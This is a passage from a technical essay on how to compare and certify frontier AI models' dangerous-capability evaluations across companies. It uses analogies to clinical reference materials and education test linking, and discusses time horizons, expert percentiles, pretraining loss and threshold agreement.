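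Some certified methods for measuring HbA1c detect all haemoglobin with glucose attached and convert the result into an HbA1c figure. This works because the two quantities rise and fall together in most people, though some inherited variants of haemoglobin can interfere with particular methods. Results from different hacking tests may be harder to convert, because skill at finding flaws in code and skill at moving unnoticed through a network may not rise and fall together as reliably in AI models.

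### A reference must behave like the real thing

A certified reference material is a sample with a certificate that states its value, along with that value's uncertainty and traceability chain. ISO 17034 requires producers to show that the material is uniform and stable and to justify the certified value. Laboratories use these materials to calibrate their methods.

A reference with the right value can still cause errors if it is not commutable. A reference is commutable when the results of different methods relate to each other in the same way for the reference as for real samples. Suppose two blood tests agree on fresh blood from patients, but a freeze-dried reference reads 7.0 on one and 7.5 on the other. A technician who lowered all the second test's results by 0.5 to match the first would make every patient's result on the second test wrong.

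The HbA1c surveys had a similar problem. After the organisers changed the sample material in 1989, the differences between method types were closer to those found with fresh blood. The current programme uses fresh pooled blood, according to the NGSP.

In AI testing, the companies' suites correspond to the methods, a frozen reference model to the reference material, and frontier models to the patients. A reference model is non-commutable if its scores change between suites by a different amount than frontier models' scores do. In the earlier example, the reference model scored 0.98 logits lower on B's suite than on A's, which put B's model 0.38 logits ahead. If frontier models dropped by only 0.50 logits, because B's tasks require long-range planning that the older reference model lacks, A's model would actually be 0.11 logits ahead. Adjusting by the reference model would then have ranked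 the two models in the wrong order.

Only a direct test can establish commutability. An institute would run the reference and several frontier models on both suites and check whether the reference's shift between suites fell within the range of theirs. In the hacking results above, for example, Model E's shift between the benchmarks was 0.20 logits larger than Model F's, with a standard error of at least 0.27, so the two models may well be commutable with each other. But a true difference of 0.7 logits would also fit the data, because even 119 tasks with ten attempts each are too few for a precise answer.

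The check requires access to frontier models and both private suites, which companies are reluctant to give. Negotiating that access once would be worthwhile if the reference also worked for later models. But an institute would have to repeat the check whenever a new training method changed what models were good at.

### What would a certificate for a model or task require?

The requirements for reference materials translate fairly directly:

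| Requirement | Reference model | Reference task |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy is the same | Identical weights, numerical precision and running software | Identical files, tools, internet access and grading |
| It stays the same | A stored copy that no company can update | No leaks into training data, and an expiry date |
| It has a certified value | Results from several institutes on reference tasks | A difficulty estimated from many models by several institutes |
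| It is commutable | Shifts between suites as frontier models do | The same relative difficulty for different model families |

AI models are easier to keep than blood samples because they don't spoil and anyone can check that two copies of a file are identical. Tasks are less durable because they can leak, so an institute would have to recertify or withdraw them regularly.

A certifier would also have to confirm that each task works. In the third joint exercise, models ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. UK AISI notes that the models could still have solved those tasks in other ways, but the faults may have lowered their scores. Before an institute certifies a task's difficulty, somebody should solve the task in the exact environment that testers will receive.

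The certified value needs a margin of error that includes differences between institutes. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 logits, the average has a standard error of about 0.12 with three institutes and about 0.07 with nine, not counting error from the limited number of tasks. The error shrinks this way only if the institutes test independently, because institutes that share the same faulty software would agree closely on a wrong value.

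Certifying a company's whole suite would be harder still. The NGSP's rule requires comparing 40 blood samples, but 40 distinct frontier models don't exist, and many of the available models are closely related. An institute could begin with something narrower by certifying, for example, that a particular reference model is suitable for linking two named cyber suites, for models up to a stated level of ability. Developers shouldn't use that model to link virology suites, because nobody would have checked its commutability there.

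## Can human working time, expert percentiles or text prediction serve as a common scale?

If Companies A and B both reported results in a unit that doesn't depend on either company's task suite, they could compare those results without sharing tasks or a certified reference model. Researchers have proposed three such units: the time a skilled person would need for the same work, a model's rank among human experts, and how accurately a model predicts text.

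### Human hours as a unit of difficulty

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the working time a skilled human needs, so the time horizon describes how hard the work is, not how long the model spends on it.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, t. They then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted this formula:

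log-odds of success = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here h is the model's time horizon, and the slope β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula closely resembles the one from item response theory, with ln h as ability and ln t as difficulty, except that METR takes the difficulties from people's times instead of models' results. If A and B each timed people on their own tasks, those times could supply the constant c that their scores leave undetermined.

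OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Models' horizons for 80 per cent success were four to six times shorter than their horizons for 50 per cent success. A factor of five between the two horizons implies a β of about 0.86, so doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.60. If A's and B's suites were equally hard, the gap of 0.61 logits between their models would mean that A's model had about twice the horizon of B's.

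Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). By then, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR needed harder tasks because the best models could complete nearly all of the old ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours on the earlier suite as unreliable. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this suite had few very long tasks, and that METR had often estimated how long they take humans instead of measuring it. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

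Long tasks also take a lot of skilled work to time. Two attempts at each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours. Adding new tasks also alters the scale a little. When METR expanded its suite in January, it acknowledged that the change slightly altered what it was estimating (METR, 2026).

Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the trend than in any single horizon, because errors in different models' horizons are strongly correlated. If a suite contains tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the error mostly cancels in a comparison of two models on that suite. Companies A and B would lose this advantage because their models attempt different suites. If each company's horizon could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors were independent, the ratio between the horizons could be wrong by a factor of about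 2.7.

### Is an hour of hacking as hard as an hour of chemistry?

Using human working time as a common scale means assuming that tasks which take people equally long are equally hard for models, which isn't quite true even within METR's suite. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that people can quickly solve some simple spatial puzzles that models can't, while models can quickly do other work that would take people extremely long. A developer that wanted a low horizon could fill its suite with tasks like those puzzles.

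Equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 models' results on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for models. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

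The differences between fields are larger. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. Its task suite includes cybersecurity, but the headline figure combines those tasks with software engineering and machine learning tasks, so it isn't a measure of hacking ability.

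Suppose A's tasks involve moving through networks and B's involve writing exploits. A's model has a two-hour horizon on A's suite, and B's model has a four-hour horizon on B's. If models succeed as often on four-hour exploit tasks as on one-hour network tasks, B's model would have a horizon of only about one hour on A's kind of work, and A's model would be ahead. To learn how the two kinds of task compare, an institute would have to run some of the same models on both, which the companies hoped to avoid.

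Work without a checkable answer is harder to place on the scale. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kwa and colleagues had already found that, among tasks that take people equally long, models do worse on "messier" ones, such as those without clear feedback. Real attacks are often messy, so a horizon measured on tidy tasks may overstate how much of an attack a model could carry out.

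### Whose hours count?

The choice of people matters at least as much as the choice of tasks. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A model with a two-hour horizon based on the contractors' times would have a horizon of 7 to 24 minutes based on the maintainers' times. With the β of 0.86 from above, the difference is 1.4 to 2.5 logits, compared with 0.61 between A's and B's scores. A company could therefore make its model look safer by timing its own most experienced staff.

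METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, and on the longer tasks only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, though it could still be biased if the harder tasks had stronger testers.

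More testers would solve only part of this problem. If people's times typically differ by a factor of 2.3, one person's time on a task is typically wrong by that factor, and the average of three people's times by a factor of 1.6. Across 100 tasks, each with a different tester, the error in the average would be about 9 per cent. But if A's testers are generally faster than B's, hiring more of them won't remove the bias. To remove it, A and B would have to recruit from the same pool and give testers the same instructions and pay.

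Pay matters because testers with little reason to hurry make models look better. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses a different horizon, based on where a model's success rate crosses that of human testers. If better-motivated people could do twice as well on METR's longest tasks, Claude 4.5 Opus's horizon by this measure would be only 35.9 minutes. Once models perform about as well as the testers, a modest change in the human baseline can completely change the result.

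### Converting benchmark results into hours

Companies might not need to time anybody if they could predict horizons from benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tried this with their capability scale, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They fitted a line to about 60 per cent of the models with METR horizons, kept the rest for validation, and arrived at this conversion:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

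C is a model's capability on their scale. The conversion had an R² of 0.85, meaning capability accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. It gives o3 a horizon of about 108 minutes, compared with METR's 110, and GPT-5 about three hours, compared with METR's 2 hours and 17 minutes. Single benchmarks fit less well, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data.

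This is a projection, so it works in one direction and only for models like those in the data. An R² of 0.85 also leaves substantial error. If the horizons in a group of models typically differ from the average by a factor of five, predictions would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.9, and a predicted horizon of two hours would have a 95 per cent interval from about 35 minutes to nearly seven hours. Such predictions may be accurate enough to follow progress across the industry, but not to decide whether one model has crossed a danger threshold.

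The conversion also applies to general capability, so if B's model is unusually good at hacking for its overall level, neither its capability score nor the horizon predicted from that score will show this.

### A model's rank among experts

A second approach is to give people the same test as the model and report the share who score lower. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and how to fix failed experiments, without including explicitly hazardous material. When the test appeared in 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 per cent and outscored 94 per cent of the experts.

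Developers still use the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out the 172 of 279 questions that require images and warns readers not to treat the text-only results as results for the whole test. The report also uses a newer test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, on which a score of 31 per cent beats the median expert, according to SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Each expert answered a subset of questions tailored to their field, which makes the comparison demanding for a model but also means that different experts took different tests. A percentile among them is fair only if the subsets were equally hard or if the analyst compares the model with each expert on that expert's own questions.

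A model's percentile depends heavily on who the experts are. Suppose a company can compare its models with general biologists, who average 20 per cent on a test, or with specialists, who average 35 per cent. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Model's score | Percentile among general biologists | Percentile among specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 97.7 | 69.1 |
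| 50% | 99.9 | 93.3 |
| 60% | 99.997 | 99.4 |
| 70% | 99.99997 | 99.98 |

A model that scores 40 per cent ranks above nearly all the general biologists but only about two-thirds of the specialists. If developer A used the first group and developer B the second, identical models would get very different percentiles.

The table also shows percentiles bunching together at the top. Among specialists, a rise in score from 40 to 50 per cent adds 24 percentile points, while a rise from 60 to 70 adds about half a point. In logits, the two improvements are almost the same size (0.41 and 0.44). With a real group of perhaps 30 specialists, models that scored 60 and 70 per cent would probably both beat everybody, so their percentiles would be the same. Even a model that beats all 30 might be better than only about 90 per cent of all such specialists.

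Percentiles are therefore most useful while models are within the range of human experts. Many models now score above that range on tests of knowledge. Even for models that don't, a percentile reflects only what the questions test. *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that the virology test measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. The laboratory trial described earlier, in which access to models didn't significantly help novices at the bench, shows why that difference matters.

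### Comparing models by how well they predict text

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a scale that requires neither tasks nor human testers. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare how well their base models predict text. A base model has been through pretraining, the first stage of training, but not the later stages that teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. It goes through a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Testers use "held-out" text, which wasn't in the training data, and calculate:

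loss = −(average of ln p)

perplexity = exp(loss)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its loss would be 0.77 and its perplexity 2.15. That perplexity means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

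OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics after an upgrade. OpenAI also saw what it calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity when the loss was below 0.8.

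Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor their models. This is attractive because every developer already measures loss, and it can give warning before anybody has written a test for a new danger. But nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which level. Pachocki expects more to emerge between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be, so a limit there would be a precaution rather than a measured danger threshold.

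### The same text in the same units

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. According to a Japanese news summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable, not the levels.

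Even the slopes need a common unit, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose A's and B's models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If A divides the passage into 250 tokens and B into 200, A would report a loss of 0.8 per token and B a loss of 1.0. That difference of 0.2 is about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the models with transformative capabilities. If both models then improved equally, B's curve would also fall 25 per cent faster. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens solves the problem, since both models have a loss of 0.2 per character.

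Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models split text into tokens. He also notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out text. The choice of text also affects the scores, because a model trained mostly on code will do well on a text set made of code. For a fair comparison, an institute would have to choose a varied, secret text set and have every company run its base model on it. This would be much cheaper than a set of mock attacks, because every token provides a result.

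### Equal loss, very different abilities

The most serious objection is that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. The table gives the losses and capability index scores that oaoage reported for four OpenAI models. The last column uses the formula above to convert Ho and colleagues' separate capability estimates into horizons.

| Model | Loss | Capability index | Predicted horizon |
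|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 7 minutes |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 46 minutes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 108 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 23 minutes |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3's predicted horizon is about 15 times as long. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four and ranks third on both other measures. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens what works. So even if A reported a lower loss than B, B's finished model could be considerably more capable.

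A limit on loss might even make this worse. Anthropic's objections, as oaoage summarises them, include that developers could shift their efforts to reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous, and that they could change the measured loss by altering how they train models or format the test. Anthropic prefers combining measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

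Loss is still useful despite these objections. Mowshowitz accepts that it measures only pretraining but supports publishing it, mainly to follow each company's progress over time. That seems right, since a sudden fall in loss would be a good reason to test a model more thoroughly before training it further.

Loss is a poor guide to any particular hazard, though. Suppose one token in a thousand in a shared text set concerns virology, and a new model's loss on those tokens falls from 1.5 to 0.5. That would be a very large improvement in predicting virology, but the overall loss would fall by only 0.001. The loss of OpenAI's models fell by that much in under three weeks, even at their slower rate. An institute could instead use a text set entirely about virology, but loss on that set would measure how well models predict writing about experiments, which is quite different from how well they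 help somebody do one.

### What each scale can show about a hazard

| Scale | What A and B would have to share | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | A pool of human testers, rules for timing them, and a success rate | How much skilled work in one field a model can do | Differences between fields, messy work, dangerous tasks that nobody can safely time |
| Expert percentile | A pool of experts and, ideally, the questions | Whether a model knows more than the experts an attacker lacks | Differences above the best experts, practical skill |
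| Loss | A text set and a unit such as characters | Whether general ability before later training is rising | Later training, particular hazards |

None of the three scales reliably measures the gap between A's model and B's. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Fithian's flat stretch and the bunching of percentiles are two examples of this problem. The three scales also don't cover propensities.

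Time horizons are the most promising of the three for setting danger thresholds, at least in cybersecurity. A regulator can ask security experts how many hours of skilled work a novice would need to mount a serious attack, but a text-prediction loss of 0.7 can't be interpreted this way. The regulator would also need to choose a success rate that fits the attacker's situation. An attacker who can try repeatedly without getting caught may need only a 50 per cent chance of success, or much less, while one with a single opportunity may want 80 per cent. Time horizons at 80 per cent are four to six times shorter than at 50 per cent.

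People may be more useful for linking A's and B's suites than for providing a scale. An institute could have the same 30 security specialists attempt tasks from both suites, under confidentiality agreements. Suppose they solve 50 per cent of A's tasks and 30 per cent of B's. B's suite is then 0.85 logits harder for people, and B's model, which solved 45 per cent of B's tasks, would be ahead of A's by 0.24 logits. The specialists would serve as a reference model and have the same weakness, since a suite that is harder for people may not be equally harder for AI. In the earlier example, B's suite was 0.98 logits harder for the reference model, which is close to the specialists' 0.85. Agreement that close would give the institute more confidence in the link. If the two estimates differed by two logits, the institute should not use people's results to compare the companies' models.

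## Do different test suites agree on which models have crossed a danger threshold?

A regulator deciding which models need stronger safeguards only has to know which side of the danger threshold each model is on, so it may not need a full common scale for companies A and B. If A's model is three logits above the threshold and B's is three logits below, the link between their test suites can be off by one logit without putting either model on the wrong side. But if B's model is only 0.2 logits below, an error of 0.3 logits can place it above the threshold.

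### Opposite verdicts on one model in five

Classification consistency is the extent to which two tests put the same test takers on the same side of a cut, the score at which the verdict changes. The simplest measure is percentage agreement. If two suites give the same verdict on 80 of 100 models, agreement is 80 per cent.

Agreement depends on the correlation r between scores on the two suites. If the two sets of scores jointly follow a bell curve and both cuts are at the median, then:

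agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula comes from geometry. Each model's score on the second suite can be split into a part predicted by its first score and an independent part. If the models are plotted with the first score on one axis and the independent part on the other, both in standard deviations, they form a round cloud. Each suite's cut is a straight line through the centre, and the angle between the two lines is arccos(r). The suites disagree only about models in the two wedges between the lines. When r is 0.81, as it was for the two mathematics tests in Virginia, the angle is about 36 degrees. The wedges take up 72 of the 360 degrees, so one model in five is above the cut on one suite and below it on the other.

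| Correlation between suites | Same verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.73 | 76% |
| 0.81 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 86% |
| 0.95 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 95% |

Suites with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 can't be expected to correlate above 0.73, so measurement error alone would put almost a quarter of models above the threshold on one suite and below it on the other. The National Research Council advises anyone linking scores from different tests to set a target for accuracy, such as classifying at least 95 per cent of pupils correctly. Two suites would need a correlation of about 0.99 just to agree with each other on 95 per cent of models.

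Suites can also disagree because their cutoffs are set at different levels. If suites A and B rank all models identically and without error, but A's cutoff is at the median and B's is half a standard deviation higher, about 19 per cent of models fall between the cutoffs and get opposite verdicts. That is nearly as many as when the suites' scores have a correlation of 0.81 and both cutoffs are at the median.

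### Close calls and rare crossings

Most disagreements concern models near the cut. With a correlation of 0.81 and both cuts at the median, the chance that the second suite confirms the first suite's verdict is:

| Distance from the cut on the first suite | Same verdict on the second |
|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 55% |
| 0.5 | 76% |
| 1 | 92% |
| 2 | 99.7% |

An average over many models can be misleading because it includes weak models that nobody was worried about. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar point about comparing a new model with an older one. Even a large measurement error wouldn't matter much far from a threshold, but a small benchmark gain close to it could be real progress towards danger.

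Percentage agreement is also misleading when few models cross the threshold. Suppose both cuts are two standard deviations above average and the correlation is still 0.81. Out of 1,000 models, the suites would classify about this many each way:

| | Above B's cut | Below B's cut |
|---|---|---|
| Above A's cut | 10 | 13 |
| Below A's cut | 13 | 964 |

A's and B's suites agree on 97.4 per cent of models, but B's suite puts 13 of the 23 models that A's suite places above the threshold below it. A suite that put every model below the threshold would agree with A's slightly more often, on 97.7 per cent of models.

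Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two suites agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Here each suite puts 2.3 per cent of models above its cut, so unrelated verdicts would agree 95.5 per cent of the time (0.023² + 0.977²). The observed agreement is 97.4 per cent, which gives a kappa of (0.974 − 0.955)/(1 − 0.955), or about 0.42. The useless suite has a kappa of 0. Kappa also depends on how common crossings are. The same correlation gives a kappa of 0.60 when the cuts are at the median, so kappas from different groups of models aren't directly comparable.

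### Comparing cuts without comparing pupils

American states set their own standards for calling a pupil "proficient", much as AI companies set their own danger thresholds. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) compares the state standards by finding the equivalent score for each on a national test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). If 70 per cent of a school's pupils meet the state standard and 70 per cent score at least 241 on NAEP, NCES estimates from that school that the standard is equivalent to a score of 241. It then combines the estimates from all the schools in the state that take part in NAEP.

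*Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (Yee and Cramer, 2026) reports that the strictest and most lenient state standards for fourth-grade reading were 49 points apart in 2022, compared with 38 in 2019 and 76 in 2013. The 2022 gap is larger than the 30 points between NAEP's own "basic" and "proficient" levels. Virginia's standard was equivalent to a NAEP score of 193, and those of Massachusetts and Rhode Island to 242. A pupil who scored 220 on NAEP would probably count as proficient in Virginia but not in Massachusetts.

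Small differences between states mean less. The technical notes to NCES's *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* list seven states that used the same reading test with the same standard, yet their NAEP equivalents ranged from 221 to 228. Sampling, teaching and differences in content between the state test and NAEP can all produce such gaps.

NCES also classes each state's standard at the highest NAEP level that its margin of error reaches. Colorado and the District of Columbia both had NAEP equivalents of 233, below the 238 needed for "proficient". But the District's estimate was less precise and its margin reached 238, so NCES classed its standard as "proficient" and Colorado's as "basic". A regulator could apply the same rule to AI models and treat any model whose margin of error reached the danger threshold as having crossed it. A developer would then have less to gain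 from a short, noisy suite, because a wider margin would make stronger safeguards more likely.

This kind of mapping can show that one threshold is stricter than another, but not whether two tests give the same result for particular test takers. Linn, McLaughlin and Thissen (2009), in *Utility and Validity of NAEP Linking Efforts*, explain that the mapping uses only the totals of a table like the one for A and B above, and fills in the cells by assumption. If 70 per cent of pupils pass each test, the two results could match for all pupils or for as few as 40 per cent. To find out, researchers need both results for the same pupils, which they have rarely had.

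Waltman (1997), in *Using Performance Standards to Link Statewide Achievement Results to NAEP*, compared results for fourth-graders in Iowa who took both NAEP and the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills in mathematics. Matching percentiles gave similar percentages of pupils at each level on both tests, across different types of community. But agreement about individual pupils was only low to moderate. At the advanced level, the tests classified two-thirds or more of the pupils differently.

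That result is close to what a bell curve predicts for a high threshold, even though the link looks very weak. In the table for A and B, 57 per cent of the models that cross the threshold on A's suite fall below it on B's, although the suites correlate at 0.81. Hazard tests mostly concern the top of the scale, so they probably have the same problem.

Waltman also tried a form of social moderation, in which judges set cut scores on the Iowa test using the written descriptions that define NAEP's levels. These cut scores were lower than NAEP's, so more pupils reached every level. Two AI companies could likewise adopt the same definition of a dangerous model and still apply different standards.

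### How three companies judge help with biological weapons

Some of the companies' definitions are close, but they aren't identical. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers known chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy, describes it as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A higher threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons. A model crosses it by functionally replacing the experts whose scarcity limits the development of such weapons.

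OpenAI's nearest equivalent to CB-1 is its "High" level in biology, which its safety report on ChatGPT agent defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. A novice may know less than a science graduate. Neither company puts a number on "significantly" or "meaningfully", so if a model raised people's chance of success at a dangerous task from 5 to 10 per cent, one company could reasonably stress that the chance had doubled and the other that it was still small.

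In spring 2025, three companies released leading models and reached different verdicts on whether they had crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI judged that o3 was "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, but still below its High level. o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the dangerous capability because it did not consistently or completely help users through the key bottleneck stages. The company published results from six multiple-choice tests and also mentioned open-ended testing. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 might have crossed its threshold, and applied stronger safeguards.

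These verdicts don't prove that the suites disagree, because each company tested its own model. Opus 4 may have been more dangerous than the others. The suites, the definitions or the companies' tolerance for uncertainty could also explain the difference. Outsiders can't tell which, because none of the companies published a full rule for turning its test results into a verdict.

No public study seems to have tested the same models with two developers' procedures and counted how often they agreed on whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 exchange of tests came closest, but the results mostly concerned behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, rather than danger thresholds. Without such a study, nobody can calculate a percentage agreement or a kappa for real hazard thresholds.

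### What a company does when it isn't sure

Some tests, such as knowledge tests, are mainly useful for ruling danger out. If a model can't answer questions that any successful attacker would need to answer, it probably can't help much with the attack, but correct answers don't prove that it can. Realistic simulated attacks can show that a model is dangerous. If novices complete one with the model's help and fail without it, the model is clearly helping, though failure with its help is weaker evidence that the model is safe. When company A relies on a knowledge test and company B on a simulation, a model that passes the first and fails the second will be above the threshold at A and below it at B, even if neither test is faulty.

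The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers can combine tests of key technical tasks with simulations. If novices working with a model perform far below experts on a key task, that is evidence that an important obstacle remains. Once a model gets past every obstacle the developer has identified, the developer can add safeguards as a precaution or run a simulation. The forum also notes that judging models separately has a weakness, because an attacker might combine one model that is good at ideas with another that is good at practical details, even though each is below the threshold alone.

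As models improve, tests that could once rule out danger no longer can, and developers have to rely more on judgment. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research had become increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already committed to writing a report on sabotage risks for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that this precaution wouldn't depend on deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold.

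Companies have handled such doubts differently. OpenAI put ChatGPT agent in the High category without definitive evidence that it belonged there. It took a similar approach to its "Critical" level in cybersecurity, announcing that, given test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a new model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) later described GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach that level.

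Anthropic, by contrast, has judged that recent models fall below CB-2, despite its doubts. It called this "a much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the later Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2, and still kept the biological safeguards on the public version of that model.

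These are different thresholds, so the comparison doesn't show that either company is generally more cautious. But two companies with the same evidence can reach opposite verdicts if they treat uncertainty differently. Suppose a model's estimated ability is 0.4 logits below the threshold, with a standard error of 0.3. A company that goes by its best estimate will put the model below the threshold. A company that requires 95 per cent confidence that the model is below will put it above, because the estimate would have to be at least 0.49 logits below the threshold to give that confidence.

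The right amount of caution depends on the costs of the two possible errors. If missing a dangerous model costs k times as much as restricting a safe one, stronger safeguards are worthwhile when:

probability that the model is over the threshold > 1/(1 + k)

If missing a dangerous model is as bad as restricting a safe one, safeguards are worthwhile when the probability that the model is dangerous is above 50 per cent. If a miss is 19 times as bad, they are worthwhile above 5 per cent. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may choose to send too many models for further assessment, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running extra tests. This is a good reason to test more, but a weaker reason to restrict models, because restrictions can keep them from biologists and security researchers with legitimate uses for them.

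Percentage agreement and kappa treat both kinds of error alike, so a regulator should also ask which models fall below one suite's cut but above the other's. In the table for A and B, requiring stronger safeguards when either suite puts a model above its cut would cover 36 models in 1,000, compared with 10 if both suites had to. OpenAI uses an "either" rule in defining its Critical level. A model qualifies if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. A company that required both abilities would put fewer models in its top category, even with the same tests.

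### Choosing the kinder suite

A developer that wants to avoid stronger safeguards could run both suites in the example and publish only the more favourable result. The number of models reported above the threshold would fall from 23 in 1,000 to 10, even though neither suite is biased. With a third suite to choose from, it would fall further.

Moving the cutoff is even simpler. FutureEd reports that the share of Oklahoma fourth-graders rated proficient in reading rose 24 percentage points between 2022 and 2024. The state had lowered its standards, and officials didn't disclose this when they released the scores. State records showed that without the change, the 2024 results would have been the same as the previous year's or slightly lower.

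Outsiders can use the NAEP mapping to notice such changes. Oklahoma's reading standard was equivalent to a NAEP score of 240 in 2022, one of the strictest in the country. In preliminary results for 2024, NCES places it in the "basic" range, below 238. The preliminary method is less thorough than the official one, and 11 states' results changed between the two versions last time, but the shift fits the records. The short government exam suggested earlier could reveal the same pattern among AI companies.

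Companies also revise their definitions, sometimes for good reasons. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying the new version better tracked the threat it was concerned about. ConductAtlas, which records changes to companies' policies, describes the revised threshold as more specific. A more specific threshold should be easier to apply consistently. But verdicts from before and after such a change aren't comparable unless the company also applies the new definition to some of its older models and publishes any verdict that changes.
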